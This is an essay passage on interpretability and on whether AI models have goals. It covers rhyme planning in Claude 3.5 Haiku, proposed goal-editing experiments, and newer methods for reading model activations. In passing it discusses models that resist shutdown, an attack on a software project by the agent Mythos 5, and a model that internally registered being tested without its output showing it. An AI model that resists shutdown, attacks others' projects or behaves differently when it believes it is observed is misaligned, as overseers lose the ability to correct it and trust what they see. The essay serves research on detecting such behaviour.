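### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports clearer evidence of an internal aim in a much smaller task. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a second line about a hunger like that of "a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the researchers found internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit", both possible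 rhymes.

They then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", which does not rhyme, it wrote a line ending in "green". In both cases, the model also changed the earlier words so that the line made sense.

The activity represented an outcome several words away, and changing it made the model take different steps towards a different outcome. We would not have expected this from a model that only had a habit of writing one likely word after another. The patching in the grid experiment did not provide this sort of evidence.

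The model's early choice of a rhyme is also compatible with explaining the model by its training. Much of the verse in the training data rhymes, and a network that anticipates the rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it, so next-token prediction could have favoured choosing a rhyme early. In this case, the design-level and goal-based explanations are both right, because representing an aim is part of what training shaped the network to do. But the aim lasted for only one line and came from the poem in the prompt, so it isn't evidence about whether the model has lasting goals.

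### Evidence that would support a goal

An interpretationist can attribute a goal without internal evidence, but a goal that fits past behaviour may fail to predict behaviour in a new situation, as happened when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. Internal evidence could help researchers foresee such a failure before they test the new situation.

The best evidence would come from changing what the system pursues separately from what it believes. Patching the goal square to a new position on the grid changes only the agent's belief about where the goal is. To change what it pursues, researchers would have to find a state that represents the kind of thing it is heading for and change it from "coin" to "gem", for example. If the agent then went to the gem by whatever route each level required, a goal would explain its behaviour better than a collection of habits. If the edit worked only in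 levels like those used in training, or changed only the next move, habits would explain it better.

The same approach could help explain the models that resist shutdown. Suppose researchers found a state in such a model that tracked whether its task was finished. They could then change that state so that the model represented the task as finished. This should stop the resistance if the model was resisting in order to finish the task, but not if it was resisting out of a habit of getting around obstacles. The test resembles moving the shutdown to after the task, but it would not depend on how the model interprets a new prompt.

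Even a successful edit to the network might not show whether the agent is pursuing coins, yellow things or round things. But if nothing in the network distinguishes a coin from any other round yellow thing, the agent cannot be choosing coins over the others.

### How much of a large model anyone can explain

Such experiments are much harder on a large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 it announced that this was no longer its main aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Newer models were also doing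 more of their reasoning without writing it down, and incidents like the one involving Mythos 5 had made it necessary to investigate what a model was thinking when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Internal evidence is still worth using. One newer method translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used this method to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

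That could help with goal-based explanation, which often fails because nobody knows what the model believes. In the attack on the software project, for example, it would help to know whether Mythos 5 had registered while it was working, and not just when someone asked, that the maintainer was real. However, the training rewards a description only for allowing the second network to reconstruct the activation, so the description may still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough yet to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

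In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that individual neurons are far easier to understand than most of the field believes. An early image-recognition network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of them were easy to interpret. If the hypothesis holds for language models, it will be easier to find out what their parts do. But researchers would still have to work out how those parts act together over a long task, which is where most of the disputes about goals arise.

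Even a full explanation of the network might not fully explain the product people use, because the product includes more than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a feature inside a model may only point to something stored elsewhere in the system. If a coding agent keeps its plan in a file and rereads it before each step, opening the file may be the quickest way to find out what the agent is trying to do.
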